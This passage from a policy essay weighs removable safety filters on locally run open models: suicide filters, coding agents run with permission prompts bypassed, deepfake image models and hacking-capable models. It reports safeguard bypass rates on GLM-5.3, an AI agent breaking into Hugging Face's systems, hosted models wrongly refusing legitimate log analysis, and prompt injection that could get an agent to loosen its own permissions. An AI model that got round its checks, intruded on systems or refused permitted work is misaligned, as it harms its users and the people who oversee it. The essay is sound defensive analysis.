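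It is less safe to assume that people who remove the filter are typical users. Those who write about suicide most often will see its messages most often, and some will tire of them. Suppose that 5% of users remove the filter but account for 20% of the potential harm, and that the filter stops half of the harm among the rest. Then 60% of the harm remains. Halving the removers' share of the potential harm would reduce that to 55%, whereas a filter that stopped 90% of the harm among those who keep it would reduce it to 28%. With these invented numbers, the developer should improve the filter before making it harder to remove.

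Real data on vulnerable users are scarce. Thinking Machines Lab's *A Safe Path to Open Weights* (2026) describes how an outside firm, Handshake AI, tested the company's open-weight model Inkling before its release. The firm examined how the model responded to vulnerable users, including on suicide and eating disorders. Staged conversations like these could help, but they can show only what a model writes, not what a distressed person does afterwards.

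The model may also cause the harm, as with the GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew. A faulty open model on a user's laptop would stay there until the user replaced it.

### An agent that could delete its owner's files

Anthropic's figures allow a rough estimate for a coding agent. A quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions started with the permission prompts bypassed, so *r* is about 0.25 if every session carries the same risk. In Anthropic's experiment, testers stopped 13.6% of dangerous commands and auto mode blocked 89%. With the prompts as the only check, about 90% of the harm would remain. With auto mode, about 33% would remain, or less if fewer people bypass a check that rarely interrupts them.

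Sessions probably don't all carry the same risk, however. Some developers bypass the checks only on a disposable machine, which would lower *r*. Experienced developers bypass them more often and may work on more valuable projects, which would raise it. The 89% also comes from a hosted model. An agent that ran entirely on a laptop would need a local checking model, which would probably be smaller and might miss more. Anthropic's figures don't show how often agents delete something their owners wanted, so even a good estimate of the remaining share wouldn't show how much is lost.

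The findings on habituation and false alarms apply almost unchanged, because the person who turns off the check is usually an owner who wants to keep the files but is tired of interruptions. Tamper protection is also relevant, because a document the agent reads could contain hidden instructions that lead it to loosen its own permissions. The agent therefore shouldn't be able to change those settings.

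### An image model used to abuse others

An image model's safety checker protects people who have no access to its settings. If a woman's former partner turns the checker off to make a fake nude picture of her, she can't turn it back on.

*Deepfakes on Demand* (2025) identified almost 35,000 downloadable models for imitating particular people, mostly on Civitai, a site for sharing image models. People had downloaded them almost 15 million times since November 2022. Of more than 2,000 that the researchers examined in detail, 96% targeted women, from celebrities to Instagram users without large followings. *Perpetuating Misogyny with Generative AI* (2025) counted 33,804 adapters, small add-ons that change what a model draws, for imitating identifiable people. The two counts probably overlap, and not every download led to a sexual image. But someone who seeks out a model of a particular woman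 to undress her is very unlikely to leave on a checker that blocks the result. For determined abusers, *r* must be close to 1, and Instagram's 99% doesn't help estimate it.

Many abusers don't seem very determined, though. *1 in 8 teens know someone targeted by deepfake nudes*, by the American child safety organisation Thorn, reports that 2% of the young people it surveyed admitted making deepfake nudes. Most of them had learned about the tools from app stores, search engines or social media. Thorn's *Deepfake Nudes & Young People* (2025) reports that 6% of teenagers in the same survey said they had been victims. The 2% is only about 24 of the roughly 1,200 people surveyed, and estimates from other surveys are far higher. *Perpetrators of AI sexual abuse often view their actions as a joke* (Hedrih, 2026) describes a survey of over 7,000 people in Australia, Britain and the United States,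 in which 3.2% said they had made, shared or threatened to share sexual deepfakes.

A boy who makes such a picture as a joke might give up if he had to remove a checker first, but someone else has already built an app without one. He will keep the setting the app came with, so the default effect works against his victim. A checker that is on by default in the original model makes no difference to him, but he might never have found the app if a store had refused to list it.

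### Do the arguments for open models support removable filters?

Lambert and Xu (2026), in *Banning Open Source AI Would Be A Mistake*, argue that a model running on a company's own machines doesn't send the company's data elsewhere. They also argue that open models give universities and start-ups an alternative to Anthropic and OpenAI, which they call a duopoly. They add that outsiders can inspect an open model and correct unwanted behaviour such as censorship.

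Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) gives a good example of wrongful refusals. In July an AI agent broke into part of the company's systems, and staff wanted to use AI to analyse a log of more than 17,000 events. They first tried hosted models, which blocked the work because the log was full of real attack commands. Staff then ran Z.AI's open-weight model GLM-5.2 on their own machines and did in hours what would usually take days. The passwords and keys in the log never left the company. Hugging Face, whose business depends on open models, adds that this is "not an argument against safety measures on hosted models".

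Most of these are reasons to publish a model, not to let people remove its filter. A local filter is as private as the model it checks, and a university that keeps one doesn't become dependent on OpenAI. Only wrongful refusals give users a reason to turn a filter off, and a narrow exception would often be enough. CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, found that GLM-5.2's safeguards allow it to help develop attacks on software, so Hugging Face's staff may not have needed to remove anything. But nobody can yet publish a model with a filter that its users can't remove, so anyone who wants the benefits of open weights has to accept removable filters.

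Critics reply that the user isn't the only person at risk and that a developer can't undo a release. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) tested GLM-5.2's successor, which can build complete cyberattacks by itself. In simulated tests, simple techniques got past its safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time. The same techniques never worked against Claude models with their safeguards on. They conclude that the model significantly increases what malicious attackers can do, though they accept that it also helps defenders. Anthropic, which published the analysis, sells closed models that compete with GLM-5.3. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* adds that attackers may be able to study an open model to find weaknesses in similar closed ones.

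*The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) answers that closed models have the same weakness. Many companies let customers retrain a hosted model, and researchers have used this to strip the safeguards from OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo. Restricting open releases would not prevent this. That is correct, but a company that retrains models on its own servers can inspect the training data, test the result and close the account, and it can do none of this once the model is on someone's laptop.

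### Does another release add risk?

Publishing a model whose safeguards are easy to remove may do little harm if attackers already have something as good. Saxe (2026), in *Restrictive AI cyber policy around both closed and open models*, argues that attackers do, and that they are unlikely to rely on closed models whose owners watch for abuse. Saxe expects restrictions to hurt defenders more than attackers, because defenders are more numerous, have more computing power and can check software before releasing it.

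A developer can add to that advantage by giving defenders the model first. Z.AI initially gave only selected security partners access to GLM-5.3, in controlled environments, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). A head start helps only if defenders use it to fix flaws before everyone else gets the model.

Thinking Machines Lab based its release decision for Inkling mainly on how much risk the model would add beyond existing open models. The company ran its own tests, had four outside organisations run others, and retrained the model to find out the worst it could do. The company concluded that Inkling was unlikely to add material risk.

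One problem with this test is that existing models keep improving. AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, estimated that GLM-5.2 was four to seven months behind the best closed models at hacking, compared with six to ten months for open models released between January and September 2025. If each of ten releases raised the expected harm by 5% over the previous one, no single release would look important, but together they would raise the expected harm by 63%. Developers should therefore also compare a new model with a fixed baseline, such as the best open model of a year earlier.

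The evidence from real attacks is still unsettled. Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview only to selected defenders because the model was so good at hacking. Lambert wrote that the world would have been more or less fine if Anthropic had accidentally released it openly in April, since little seemed to have changed in the month after GLM-5.3 came out. Then, in October, there was a wave of serious software flaws. In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, Lambert (2026) largely stands by the claim but is "nervous about it" and no longer sure that "fine" is the right word.

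Lambert also points out that finding a flaw is only one step in an attack. The research group Epoch AI used GLM-5.3 to make a web page that could steal files from any Firefox user who opened it, but a criminal would still have to get people to open the page. Each further step gives defenders another chance to stop the attack, whether or not they control the model.

Saxe's argument works best for hacking, where both sides can use the same model. It doesn't work for fake nude pictures, because a more capable image model doesn't help the person in the picture. Similar tools may already exist for still images, as defenders of open image models can argue, but a new kind of model can do things those tools can't. The Internet Watch Foundation's *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material (CSAM)* reports that the British charity's analysts found 3,443 AI-generated videos of child sexual abuse in 2025,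 compared with 13 in 2024. The charity warns that its totals depend partly on where analysts look and what the public reports, and notes that many more open video models became available in 2025.

A single government can't solve this problem by restricting its own developers. Hedlin (2026), in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*, notes that most of the capable open models are Chinese and wants the United States to make safer ones a national priority. That would give ordinary users a better default, but people who want a model without safeguards could still choose one. Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, argues that export controls can still work at certain chokepoints.

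### Which measures would help?

| Measure | Who could adopt it | Whom it would affect | What it couldn't stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filters on by default | Makers of local applications | Ordinary users | Anyone who chooses another application |
| Separate switches for separate risks | Makers of local applications | Users who object to one filter | Someone who turns off the filter meant to restrain them |
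| Leaving out dangerous knowledge | Model developers, before training | All users, including legitimate specialists | Harm that needs only general skills |
| Checks at repositories and app stores | Hugging Face, Civitai, Apple, Google | Casual users and people who publish models | Private copies |
| Action where harm occurs | Police, social media companies, software makers, device owners | Offenders and potential victims | Harm that happens before anyone notices |

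Filters on by default would most help the man with depression and the owner of the coding agent. The application's maker would have to accept a slower program that needs more memory, and a competitor without a filter would do better in a speed test. A user who gets tired of too many false alarms may also switch to an altered model, which lacks the trained-in refusals as well as the filter.

Separate switches would reduce that problem. Suppose that 20% of users want to write violent fiction and turn off the only switch, which also controls the suicide filter. If these users are as vulnerable as everyone else and the filter stops 90% of the harm among people who keep it, 28% of the harm would remain. If a separate switch meant that only 2% turned off the suicide filter, about 12% would remain. The 2% is a guess, but a trial could measure the real figure by randomly giving users one switch or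 several. A filter that follows written rules, such as gpt-oss-safeguard, should make separate switches fairly easy to build. Separate switches would not stop the man making fake nude pictures, because he would turn off the filter that blocks them.

Of these measures, only leaving dangerous knowledge out of training changes the model itself for people who remove every filter. If it eliminates a share *k* of the potential harm for all users, the remaining harm becomes (1 − *k*) times the original formula. With *r* = 0.95 and *c* = 0.9, eliminating half of the potential harm would reduce the remaining harm from 96% to 48%, far less than even a perfect removable filter would leave. But the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) calls the technical safeguards for open models immature overall, and *Beyond the Binary* (2026) describes them as early-stage.

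None of the three local uses depends much on rare knowledge, however. A developer can't stop an agent from deleting files by hiding the delete command, because the agent needs that command for ordinary work. An image model's developer could leave out all sexual pictures, but users can train a model to draw what it previously couldn't, as the add-ons on Civitai show. Withholding knowledge is more promising for specialised dangers such as biological weapons.

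Checks at repositories and app stores could reach the casual abusers whom a default filter misses. *Deepfakes on Demand* found that the hosting sites' rules against fake sexual images of real people had loopholes and that the sites enforced them poorly. Better enforcement could achieve a good deal because distribution is concentrated. 10a Labs found that three accounts had published 52% of the compressed copies of altered language models on Hugging Face. One of those accounts and its models have since disappeared from the site. Copies on other sites and on people's own computers would remain.

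Stores would also have to decide what to ban. If GitHub took down every application that 10a Labs identified, it would remove three ambiguous applications for every explicitly malicious one. A fair rule would be based on what an application is for, which is easy to judge when an app advertises undressing people in photographs but harder when it is a general chatbot built on an altered model.

Protections at the point where harm would occur work whether or not anyone kept a filter. If a developer bypasses every check and an agent deletes their files, an automatic backup restores them, provided the agent can't delete the backup too. A software company that fixes a flaw protects its customers from attacks through that flaw, whichever model the attacker uses. For the man with depression, a friend who notices that something is wrong may matter more than any setting on his laptop.

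Britain has begun to target the tools used to make abusive images as well as the images themselves. In January, The Star's *AI used to generate thousands more child abuse videos in 2025* (2026) reported that it would soon be a crime to possess, supply or modify an AI model adapted to produce child abuse images. The Internet Watch Foundation's *AI-generated Child Sexual Abuse Imagery* describes a ban on "nudification" tools and plans to let designated bodies test whether models can produce child abuse images. Companies still have no legal duty to test models for safety before release. These laws barely affect people who use image models lawfully, so they are easier to justify than a restriction on everyone.

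Their weakness is that the police have to find out first. In Thorn's survey, 62% of young people who hadn't been victims said they would tell a parent if someone made a deepfake nude of them, but only 34% of victims had. By the time anyone reports a picture, the victim's classmates may already have copies, and deleting the model that made it won't remove those copies.
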